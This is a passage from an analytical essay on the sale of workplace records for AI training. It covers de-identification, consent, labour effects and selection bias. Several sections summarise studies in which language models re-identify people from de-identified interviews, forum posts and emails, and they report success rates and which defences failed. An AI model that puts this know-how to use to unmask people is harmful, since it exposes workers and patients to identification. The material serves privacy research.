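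Publicly funded teaching is a harder case. A government could argue that taxpayers paid for a teacher's lesson plans, which is the same argument other employers make. Recordings of lessons also include children, who are required to attend. A survey in Scottish schools shows how easily officials can lose people's trust. According to medConfidential's article on the Adolescent Health Study, which quotes BBC reports, more than 130,000 pupils answered questions on subjects including their sexual experiences, after reading on the form that nobody would share the information. A charity created by the government later advertised the data to outside researchers. After an outcry, the government and researchers deleted it.

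Outside medicine, the public has its strongest claim to engineering safety records, because a report of a cracked part or a misread instrument can save lives. But many of these reports exist only because someone promised to protect the people who write them. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports, and the regulator generally agrees not to use the reports to impose penalties. NASA then publishes many of them in a database that anyone can search, including AI developers. Members of Congress were trying to protect the same kind of promise when they asked Google to leave voluntary safety reports out of its purchase from Spirit Airlines.

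## Whether removing identities settles the dispute

NASA can publish pilots' reports of their own mistakes because it removes the names first. Many people would like to settle the dispute over work records the same way. American health privacy law lets a hospital sell de-identified records without asking patients, and a judge let Google buy Spirit Airlines' emails on the condition that a contractor de-identifies them. The bill in Washington state would ban the sale of workers' data even after de-identification. Whether de-identification works is only part of the disagreement. Someone who is sure it works can still support the Washington bill if they think a company shouldn't sell its workers' skill without asking them.

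### One email and four ways to de-identify it

Suppose Tom, who works in support at the accounting-software company, emails a new colleague about a customer:

> Hi Priya, Marta Lund at Quayside Dental (555 0142) is locked out again. Don't send a reset link yet! She changed her password on 3 March, but the payroll add-on still has the old one and keeps trying it until the account locks. Clear the add-on first, then reset. I should know, I built the thing, for my sins. Tom

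The simplest method is to remove everything on a list of identifiers. Software finds the names, the phone number and the date, and replaces each with a label such as "[name]". But the email still reveals that its writer built the payroll add-on, which may be true of only one person. It also still contains the phrase "for my sins", which may appear in half of Tom's emails.

An expert can instead assess the risk by asking who will receive the archive, what else they could look up, and how likely they are to work out who Tom is. She might cut the sentence about building the add-on, or keep it and let only a few approved researchers read the archive. This is more thorough than following a list, but she has to guess what other people can find out, and her estimate may be wrong a year later.

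A third method replaces real details with invented ones, so that Tom becomes Alan and Quayside Dental becomes Mill Lane Opticians. If the software misses a real name, readers can't easily tell it from the false ones. But the changes can also make the record misleading. If the software moved Marta's password change to a date after the lockout, Tom's diagnosis would make no sense. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models that de-identify clinical notes, warns that mistakes can change medically relevant facts.

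Developers also want Tom's name replaced with "Alan" in every message, so that they can follow a fault from the complaint to the repair. Constantin (2026) reports in *Spirit Airlines data* that the original sale agreement required the de-identified data to keep such links, a property called referential integrity. The links make an archive more useful, but if one email reveals who "Alan" is, everything else "Alan" wrote can be traced to Tom.

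If Tom had phoned Priya, software could alter his voice in her recording. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) describes a research competition in which systems had to make each utterance sound like a different speaker without distorting the words or the emotion. The altered recording would have a different voice, but it would still include his statement that he built the add-on.

Whichever method the company chooses, the email still explains that you should clear the add-on before you reset the password.

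### What de-identification software misses

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested the first method on 100 real notes about children with cancer at a Texas hospital. Trained staff had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. A purpose-built tool from Stanford removed 75.9 percent of them, though it ran without the list of patients' details it normally uses. The best language model removed 96 percent, leaving 211 in the notes.

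Many of the missed identifiers were local, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. Once the researchers told the model to look for local identifiers, the number it missed fell from 61 to 13. The models also removed 414 items that the staff hadn't marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged every one to be a real identifier, so the staff's markings were incomplete. A company's archive contains many project names and abbreviations that outsiders wouldn't recognise, and a seller who has closed the company may have nobody left to explain them.

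### Naming people from what they wrote

Removing every direct identifier still leaves facts that a reader can look up. Wen and Li (2026) ran the most relevant test of this in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They then asked AI models to name each person. The best models, which could search the web, identified 47 to 48 percent. Three models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching, from what they had learned in training. For the six best configurations, 89 to 97 percent of the names given with high confidence were correct.

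Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved:

| Defence | Average success of the models |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of identifiers | 75.1% |
| Masking the remaining names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the models not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

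After the masking, at least one model could still name the person in 85 percent of these interviews. False details worked better, preventing every model from naming the person in 44 of the 143, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The instruction worked best on average, though a person who wanted the names would leave it out.

These numbers overstate the danger to most workers, because people who answer questions about themselves on Reddit tend to have a public profile. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. Professors have distinctive lists of publications, while many actors share the same credits. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifiers, and found 43 likely matches, or 3.4 percent. They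 couldn't confirm any of the matches, because the published data doesn't include names.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real names they could confirm because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent correctly named 67 percent of the users, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. It named the wrong person 25 times, an error that would matter a great deal to someone whose manager wrongly thought they had written a complaint.

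The amount of text greatly affects how easily someone can be identified. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of comments about films by the same Reddit user. At a setting where nine in ten matches were right, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. If Tom wrote thousands of emails and they all carry the name Alan, he is much easier to find than Marta, who may appear in only one.

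Tom's colleagues might recognise his writing without any facts about him. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether software could identify the writers of emails from Enron. After they removed signatures and quoted text, one program picked the right author out of 20 for 85 percent of messages, and another for 58 percent. Guessing would have succeeded 5 percent of the time. When an AI assistant rewrote the messages to sound clear and professional, the programs' accuracy fell to roughly 55 and 19 percent. But rewriting hardly affected the second program's accuracy on news articles, because each journalist covered a particular subject. Rewriting would likewise do little to hide an employee who is the only person to write about the payroll add-on.

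### When the risk was low

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure in *Paradox of De-identification*, using 222,949 clinical notes from NYU Langone. They removed the identifiers that American health privacy law lists, then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient, such as sex, borough and type of insurance. An attacker who used those guesses to search a complete list of the hospital's patients would pick the right person at most 0.34 percent of the time, or about once in 300 tries. That is about 37 times better than guessing the most common values.

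Jiang and colleagues consider this risk too high, since the same rate across the US urban population would expose more than 800,000 people. A real attacker might identify fewer patients without the complete patient list, or more by using a rare illness or a social media post. The model could also guess a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone somewhat better than chance, and deleting the diagnosis would make a medical note useless.

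*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) also reports that the risk of recovering a person's exact name was fairly small, unless the attacker had the original document or a short list of candidates. A former manager may have both the original and such a list, which a stranger who buys a company's archive usually lacks.

More careful rewriting can help too. *Anonpsy* (2026) describes a system that rewrites psychiatric case histories while keeping their structure. Human raters judged the risk of recognising the patient at 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.80 for ordinary rewriting by a language model. But the raters only estimated the risk, and nobody tried to identify the patients.

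Voice recordings show a similar pattern. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026), Franzreb, Das and colleagues could identify speakers in a popular dataset of people reading books aloud by their vocabulary, because each had read such different books. Even a perfect voice changer wouldn't prevent that. In a dataset of spontaneous speech, vocabulary identified only a few speakers. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) warns that the danger is greater in long recordings, where word choice and grammar can identify a person even from an imperfect transcript. So altering voices may protect a customer who phoned once about a password fairly well, but it may protect an agent who took hundreds of calls much less.

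### What a trained model repeats

Even if a buyer never publishes the archive, a model trained on it could repeat parts of it to strangers. Researchers call this extraction, and it is easy to overestimate because a model can also produce common phrases that were not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared training text with similar text from outside the training data. It tested whether the open model OLMo 2 32B, given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, continued it exactly for ten tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model did so for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data and about 1.84 percent of passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text.

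A model can retain traces of longer passages that nobody would ever see in its output. In tests on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised even when the model had only about a $10^{-27}$ chance of producing it.

Fine-tuning on a smaller archive is closer to what developers do with work records. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested fine-tuned models that fill gaps in a text. One with 8 billion parameters reproduced at most 0.41 percent of passages word for word, and only when the researchers supplied part of each passage. At that rate, a model fine-tuned on a million emails would reproduce up to 4,100 of them, but an outsider would first need to know part of each email's text.

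*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that memorisation also increases with model size and with how often a text is repeated. A model is therefore more likely to repeat the disclaimer at the bottom of every company email than Tom's advice to Priya. De-identifying records before training also leaves the model with fewer real names to repeat, but the model could still repeat a trade secret.

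Tom may find none of this reassuring if he objects to a company copying his skill. A model can learn to clear the add-on first even if it cannot reproduce any sentence he wrote.

### Privacy claims and expertise claims

Suppose de-identification worked perfectly, so that nobody could connect the email to Tom or Marta. Marta would have little left to complain about, unless she objected to the new purpose itself. Tom could no longer complain that strangers might recognise him from his messages, but he could still complain that the company sold what he knows about lockouts without asking or paying him. Making identification harder weakens privacy claims but not claims about expertise, because the expertise is what the buyer wants.

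Google bid $10 million for Spirit's archive. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson said the company would receive no personal information from the data, and that the company said it had "no interest" in any. If so, Google was bidding only for the data that remains once personal information is removed.

People who build de-identification tools also try to preserve the professional content of records. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a tool for Greek clinical notes, reports that the tool removed 93.4 percent of indirect identifiers and kept 546 of 554 clinical abbreviations. Abbreviations are only a rough stand-in for a doctor's judgement. A hospital would still count keeping them as a success, but a doctor who doesn't want a model to imitate her might not.

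The employer can still reply that Tom's wage paid for his method, but removing his name from the email does not make that reply any stronger.

A claim based on likeness is a partial exception, because it weakens if heavy rewriting removes Tom's favourite phrases and the model no longer sounds like him. But in customer support, a friendly tone is part of the skill, so rewriting that protects his likeness may also make the chats less valuable for training. Rewriting would do less damage to an archive of engineering repairs, where the buyer mainly wants the diagnosis.

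De-identification can even make an expertise claim harder to satisfy. Once nobody knows which messages Tom wrote, nobody can pay him for them or remove them if he refuses to let them be used. Somebody could keep a key that links the pseudonym "Alan" to Tom, but a leaked key would expose everyone in the archive. Paying all staff equally would avoid this problem, but Tom would then earn no more than a colleague whose emails showed no expertise.

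Hong reports that the flight attendants' union said in a court filing that its "interest is in confidentiality" and that it didn't want to prevent Spirit's estate from making money from data. Strong de-identification could resolve most of this privacy objection. It would not have resolved a demand for a share of the $10 million, had the union made one.

### What an audit could settle

The privacy question is largely factual, and better evidence could narrow it. The tests above used generated interviews, public profiles, hospital notes and old Enron emails, all imperfect substitutes for the archives that brokers now sell. A better test would take a real company archive after commercial de-identification and, with the staff's agreement, ask independent researchers to identify people in it. The company could check every answer against the true names. The researchers could publish separate results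 for strangers and former colleagues, and for people who wrote ten messages and people who wrote ten thousand. They could also test whether a model trained on the archive reproduces messages from it more often than similar messages from elsewhere.

They would need to repeat the audit, because the tools are improving fast. GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from April 2025, used web search to name 42 percent of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 percent. Copies of an archive may also reach people who never promised not to identify anyone in it. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy start-up, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is copied, licensed or breached, "someone always finds an opening" to connect the data.

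If the audit identified nobody, Marta could stop worrying, but Tom could still say that the company should have asked him before it sold his know-how. If the audit identified everyone, Marta would have a strong complaint, but that wouldn't mean that Tom deserves a fee for showing Priya how to fix a lockout. That depends on what his wage bought and what rights he kept. A legislator who cares only about privacy could therefore exempt de-identified records from a ban on sales once audits showed that the risk of identification was low, but one who thinks workers have a right to a say over their expertise would have no reason to do so.

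## Whether people lose when AI learns from their work

Tom can object to the sale of his know-how whatever happens to him afterwards, but much of the case for paying him depends on whether he ends up worse off. If a model trained on his emails makes his job easier and his pay stays the same, few people will think his employer owes him much. They may think differently if he loses his bonus or his job as a result. Most of the evidence so far is about workers who use an AI tool or whose jobs AI can partly do, and much less is about the people whose records trained the tool.

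### Winners and losers in two call centres

The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied introduced its tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. Only two employees of the AI firm ran the training sessions, so agents in the same team often got access months apart. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's work after she got the tool with the change in other agents' work over the same months. Of the 5,172 agents in the data, 1,636 got access. On average, access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.3, from about two.

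The weakest agents gained most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, success in solving problems and customer satisfaction before they had the tool. Once they had it, the bottom fifth solved 36 percent more problems per hour. The top fifth solved no more than before, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour with the tool, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

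The AI firm had given extra weight to top performers' chats when it trained the tool, so the people who contributed most of the skill got the least help from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool's suggestions distracted these workers, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The fall in quality came from the suggestions, which would presumably have distracted them just as much if the firm had trained the tool on other people's chats, so it isn't evidence that workers lose when a company trains on their records.

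The researchers had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay, and that the tool may have raised these bonuses at first. But companies commonly raise their targets when too many people reach them. For example, agents might earn a bonus for solving 2.5 problems an hour. With the tool, a new agent rises from 1.8 to 2.6, while an expert stays at 3. If the company then raises the target to 3.2, the expert loses her bonus even though she works as well as before. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an expert could plausibly lose pay this way while keeping her job.

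*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stronger test at a larger company. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some of its customer service agents an assistant that diagnoses the problem and drafts a solution at the start of a chat. Weaker agents again gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents seem to have spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. They also used the assistant less than their colleagues and were more sceptical of it, so blind trust in its suggestions probably doesn't explain their worse results.

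### Jobs, wages and the value of experience

An agent who solves more problems doesn't necessarily earn more, and her employer may need fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant early effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied in Denmark, including customer support, software development and law. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they matched surveys of about 25,000 workers with official records of their pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

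American payroll records showed worse results for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two other economists, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer service and software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed little. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, which may explain some of the fall, although the researchers tried to account for changes that affected whole firms.

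An AI tool can make a new agent much better at her job, but it can also lead her employer to hire fewer new agents. A study of people who already have the job can show the improvement, but it leaves out the people who were never hired.

Experienced workers may risk losing some of their skill premium, the extra pay that greater skill earns. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang looked for this on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026). They followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to UX Tigers, a website about user experience, the study found that credentials and reputation now matter less in hiring. If so, a translator with ten years of good reviews has less of an advantage over a beginner who uses a chatbot. Like the wage studies, this one measures the effect of AI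 in general, and a translator could lose that advantage even if no developer had ever used their work.

How much a worker loses may also depend on whether her employer can separate the tasks in her job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026) that when the tasks can't be separated, AI improves the worker's performance but doesn't remove her, which protects both her job and her share of the revenue. A company can easily send password resets to a bot and leave the other calls to people. It is harder to separate a doctor's questions from her physical examination of the patient, because what she feels with her hands determines what she asks next.

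### Workers who say they trained their replacements

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after installing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. Cyber Daily quoted a spokesman as saying that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on those that "need empathy and experience". The Market Online reports that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, managers had to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

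The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted to Information Age that it had made an "error". Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, quotes the bank's statement that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave voluntarily.

One of the workers, who had been at the bank for 25 years, later said she had unwittingly trained the chatbot that took her job. She had written and tested answers for it. If her account is right, the bank paid her to do this work, so this wasn't a case of reusing old calls. She complains that nobody told her what the work might lead to. This is a good complaint, but it supports a duty to inform workers more directly than it supports a right to control records. It is also unclear whether the chatbot she worked on was the voice bot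 the bank cited as its reason for the cuts.

In *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*, law professor De Stefano retells a case from the Guardian about an academic editor who kept her job but lost pay. A company asked her to correct the work of new "assistant editors", who she later discovered were an AI system. The company then reduced her fee, although she said correcting the system could take longer than editing from scratch. De Stefano thinks workers in this position do two jobs for one wage, because they produce today's work and also the material that may automate it.

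He also cites a Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers, who produce and check training data for AI. In it, 52 percent said they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent said the same of their own jobs. These answers reflect what the workers believed the training was for, and the survey can't show how many of them will be right. The workers also knew they were training AI, unlike a support agent whose old calls a company sells.

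Cases like these are good evidence that workers can lose, but they aren't good evidence of how often this happens, because a worker who feels cheated is more likely to talk to a reporter than one whose tool saves her an hour a day.

### What workers and customers gain

New agents at the software company learned much faster with the tool. After two months, agents who had it from their first day were solving 2.5 problems an hour. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

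The agents may also have learned something lasting. When the AI system crashed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had usually followed its suggestions improved, while those who had often ignored them did not. Crashes were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but the results suggest that at least some agents were learning from the suggestions rather than merely copying them.

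The job also became more pleasant. Customers wrote more politely, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. New agents became less likely to quit, though this result is weaker because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. Alibaba's customers got faster service and gave higher ratings, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the solutions may not have been better.

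Whether cheaper support leads to lower prices depends on competition. A company with few rivals can keep the savings. If prices fall, support agents also benefit as customers, for example when they phone their own bank. Better service might also lead people to ask for help more often, which would protect some jobs.

None of these gains has to come at the top agents' expense. Suppose a company employs 100 equally paid agents and the tool saves 12 percent of their hours, which is worth 12 salaries. If the company gave a quarter of this to the 20 best agents, each could get a 15 percent raise, and nine salaries would be left to pay for the tool and add to profit. An employer could therefore make sure that the agents whose work trained the tool don't lose from it. But it has little reason to do so unless they can refuse to let their work be used for training or leave for a better offer.

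### Whether workers hold back what they know

Workers who expect to lose may respond with knowledge withholding, which means documenting or revealing less of their expertise because the record may be used against their interests. The bargaining model by Cullen and colleagues predicts this, and they tested it in an online experiment in early 2025. Each of their 1,039 participants watched a two-minute video about AI at work. Only one version explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees. The participants then said what they would be unwilling to give their employer:

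| Unwilling to | Not told about training | Told about training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% | 0.236 |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | 0.030 |
| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% | 0.065 |
| Share work-related messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% | 0.082 |
| Share their personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% | 0.062 |

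The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the video had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05, and only the difference for documentation is. All five differences are in the same direction, though, and an average of the five measures rose from 12.8 to 17.2 percent, with a p-value below 0.05. Participants who learned about training were not significantly more likely to say they would slow down or do worse work under monitoring.

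Participants faced no consequences for these answers, so someone who tells a researcher that she would refuse to document her work might still do it when her manager asks. Even among those who had just watched a video about AI copying their skills, no more than a quarter refused any given request.

Many participants earn money from surveys, so Cullen and colleagues then asked what payment each would want for a 100-minute survey to train an AI model that answers surveys. Participants who hadn't heard about training on work records asked for $49 on average. When the question added that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high, the average was $37, which is a small example of how sellers undercut each other. Participants who had heard about such training asked for more in both cases, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

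In a second round, researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for permission to use the answers they had already given. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the March 2026 draft, 41 percent of those told that AI could train on such data refused, compared with 25 percent of the control group. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large in groups of this size. This is much better evidence than the first round, because people who refused gave up real money. But the share who refuse evidently depends on how researchers ask. In the first round, when they simply asked for permission, only about 5 percent of the control group refused.

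### What workers think is fair

Participants in the first round also said whether they agreed that employers should have the right to what workers create on the job, including recordings of how they work, because employers pay for the work. In the control group, 50 percent agreed, 36 percent were neutral and 14 percent disagreed. The video about training nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from 5.8 to 11.3 percent, but about 47 percent still agreed. Many workers evidently accept that paying wages gives employers this right, even after they learn what a company can do with the records.

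Those who had watched that video also judged three policies. The paper's text says about 70 percent favoured individual ownership, but its chart shows 63.8 percent. In the chart, 46.0 percent supported collective ownership and 45.7 percent supported a ban on training with work data. Collective ownership had the most opponents, at 16.6 percent. Workers thus preferred the policy that would do little for most of them in Cullen and colleagues' model. They may not have realised that they could undercut each other, or they may dislike having colleagues decide for them.

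About 69 percent of participants would neither give up any salary for individual ownership nor want extra pay to accept it. On average, participants would give up about 2 percent of their salary for it.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they may not be typical of professionals. All had full-time jobs, and many were managers, programmers or accountants. Only about 1 percent, roughly 11 people, worked in law, and about 7 percent were health-care practitioners. A third belonged to a union, more than three times the national share. People who sell their answers online may be unusually relaxed about selling data, or unusually aware that AI could replace them, so it is hard to say which way this skews the results.

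For *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 61 people more selectively, though also through an online panel. All worked in human resources, marketing, sales or management and had done similar tasks in their jobs. Each handled a realistic problem, such as a customer demanding a discount, and explained the decision to two simulated colleagues. Software turned this into reusable instructions. Thirty of 31 participants agreed to share the instructions when they would go to other professionals, compared with 23 of 30 when they would go to AI systems. The difference is statistically significant but comes from only a few refusals, and most participants were willing to teach an AI system when asked. Those who agreed to AI use were more reluctant to share their conversations than their finished work.

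A worker who does withhold expertise may be worse off. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that when staff work through an AI assistant, every correction they make can become training data. The only way to withhold expertise may be to stop using the assistant, and a support agent who did that would lose the help her colleagues get.

### The supply of future experts

The records can get worse even if workers hold nothing back, because workers who let AI do most of their work may never acquire the skill that made earlier records valuable. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models this possibility mathematically.

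In Cai's model, a worker tries to match her action to a situation that keeps changing, much as a support agent has to keep up with new versions of the software. Her expertise $h$ measures how precisely she understands the situation. If she does the work herself, she also learns an amount $l$. Her expertise in the next period, $h'$, is given by

$$\frac{1}{h'} = \frac{\rho^2}{h + l} + \frac{1}{q}$$

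where $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much of the old situation persists, and $q$ is larger when new changes are smaller. Suppose $\rho^2$ is 0.9, $q$ is 10 and she starts with an expertise of 4. If she does her own work and learns 3 each period, her expertise rises and settles at about 4.6. If she leaves the work to AI and learns only 0.5, it falls to 3.3 in the next period and eventually to 2.5.

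In the full model, skilled workers learn more from each task, so they have more reason to keep doing their own work. Workers who start below a certain skill level fall into the trap of relying on AI, losing skill and never finding it worthwhile to catch up. The records of their work also get worse, because their actions mostly repeat information the system already had. Each worker is harmed by her own loss of skill but not by the damage to everyone else's AI, so workers use AI more than is good for society.

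Cai estimates the effects with numbers chosen to match real wages and careers. When all new workers start with little skill, a planner who took the damage to the data into account would cut average AI use by more than half. People would eventually be about 12 percent better off over their lifetimes, but the gain is only about 0.3 percent after subtracting the output lost while they rebuilt their skills. Even a planner would leave some low-skilled workers dependent on AI. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about the next generation of experts than to restrict AI today.

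Some evidence supports its assumptions. In a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies found growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before the clinics introduced AI. Cai also cites a 25 percent fall in weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, after the release of ChatGPT. By contrast, call-centre agents who followed their AI tool's suggestions seemed to learn from them. Cai replies that moderate use can help people learn, and that the trap requires only that heavy reliance slows learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign that the call-centre tool got worse, but they could observe it for only a matter of months.

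The model matters least where a computer can check the result. An AI system can practise mathematics without new human examples because it can tell whether a proof works, and a support tool can learn something from whether the customer managed to log in. In law or medicine, the result of a decision may take years to appear, and people may never agree on whether it was right. Developers in those fields have more reason to worry about who will produce good records in twenty years.

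Giving workers control over their records would solve only part of this problem. If Tom refuses to let anyone train AI on his emails, Priya can still use a tool trained on another company's records, and she may never learn to trace a lockout herself. Payment could do more to keep experts contributing. Top agents at the software company followed the tool's suggestions more often over time and had little reason to write something better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that employers may need to reward workers for good training examples as well as for helping customers.

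## How permission rules change whose work is imitated

Some experts stop supplying good records because nobody rewards them. Others refuse permission, so developers train only on records from those who agree. If experts who agree work differently from those who refuse, the dataset has a selection effect, meaning that the people whose records it includes differ from the people whose work it should represent. Each permission rule lets a different party decide, so each one selects different people.

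### A thousand clinicians

Suppose a health service has 1,000 clinicians. When a patient might have a bacterial infection, 600 of them prescribe antibiotics cautiously and 400 prescribe freely. A developer asks all of them for permission to train on their records. Only 30 percent of the cautious clinicians agree, perhaps because they are cautious about AI too, but 60 percent of the others do. The dataset then holds the records of 180 clinicians who prescribe cautiously and 240 who prescribe freely. Those who prescribe freely make up 57 percent of the clinicians in the dataset, though they are only 40 percent of the clinicians in the health service.

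Asking clinicians for permission to use their records can change the advice that patients get, even if no clinician changes how she treats patients. Suppose that for a certain kind of sore throat, cautious clinicians prescribe antibiotics to 25 percent of patients and free prescribers to 80 percent. If every clinician sees equally many such patients, 47 percent of these patients get antibiotics across the health service, but 56 percent do in the dataset of clinicians who agreed. A tool that always displays its most probable suggestion would advise against antibiotics if it were trained on everyone's records, but would recommend them every time if it were trained only on the records of those who agreed.

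### Weighting records by consent rate

The developer can correct the mix by making a record count for more when few people like its author agreed. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that agreed, and clinician $i$ belongs to group $g(i)$, training maximises

$$\sum_{i} \frac{1}{r_{g(i)}} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Each cautious clinician now counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.33 people, and each free prescriber as 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The 180 cautious clinicians count as 600 and the 240 free prescribers as 400, so the model's probability of prescribing returns to 47 percent. The drawback is that the oddities of a few people now have more influence. By a standard formula, the 420 weighted clinicians provide about as much information as 375 equally weighted ones.

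The method needs the consent rates, which may be hard to get. To learn that only 30 percent of cautious clinicians agreed, someone has to count the cautious clinicians who refused, and the most obvious way to identify them is from the records they declined to share. The health service might have prescribing totals it can use instead. A developer that buys an archive from a broker may not know whose records are missing.

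If every cautious clinician refuses, the weight is undefined (1/0), and adding other people's records won't show what a cautious clinician does. If six of the 600 agree, each counts 100 times, and the model learns cautious practice from only six people. Weighting also assumes that within each group, the people who agree work like the people who refuse. The 180 who agreed may be the least cautious of the cautious clinicians, in which case the weighted data would represent the group in the right proportion but understate how cautious it is.

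### Who agrees to share medical records

Most of the evidence on consent is about patients rather than clinicians. A 2009 review in the *BMJ* by Kho and colleagues covered 17 studies that asked a total of about 160,000 patients for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed differed from the other patients in age, sex and race, but not in a consistent direction. For example, of the 15 studies that reported ages, seven found no difference and one found that participants were younger, according to *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026). A hospital therefore can't use another study's results to correct for missing patients, and has to find out who is missing from its own data.

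Zheng and colleagues could compare patients who joined a study with those who didn't because they had permission to review charts without written consent. They followed 2,202 men who were having a first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in Durham, North Carolina. The hospital had also invited these men to join a separate study that required a signature and a blood sample, and 56 percent signed. The biopsies found cancer in 58 percent of the men who signed and 69 percent of those who didn't. Black men signed at about the same rate as the others, so weighting the data by race would have corrected almost none of this gap. Some men who refused to give blood may have been willing to share their records, so the gap might be smaller if a study asked only for records.

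Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) describe in *REPRESENT* how Geneva's university hospital posted a consent form to 44,819 people who had recently stayed there. Of these, 23 percent signed, 6 percent refused, and most of the rest never replied. Of those who signed, 64 percent were Swiss, compared with 48 percent of those who didn't reply. Patients with dementia or a drug problem were less likely to sign. Giving extra weight to the foreign patients who signed might not correct the imbalance, because the hospital initially sent the form in French and those who signed may be unusually settled in the city. The hospital's data protection policy also prevented the researchers from comparing the 2,761 patients who refused with the rest.

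An opt-out rule treats silence as agreement, so it would have kept most of the Geneva patients. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of health records. In the only study that tried both rules, 21 percent of people agreed under opt-in and 96 percent stayed in under opt-out. In the opt-in studies, people who agreed were more likely to be men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. But the average consent rate in those studies was 84 percent, so the rate depends a lot on how researchers ask. A Dutch code of conduct lets researchers proceed without consent if asking would produce a low or selective response that they couldn't correct, and if further conditions are met.

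There is less evidence about which professionals agree to let their records be used. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall*, which covers studies in which researchers interview doctors about their own patients' charts, warns that doctors who keep good records may be more willing to take part. A developer might welcome that bias, but it would be wrong to say that the resulting model imitates an average doctor.

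### Companies that sell and people who need the money

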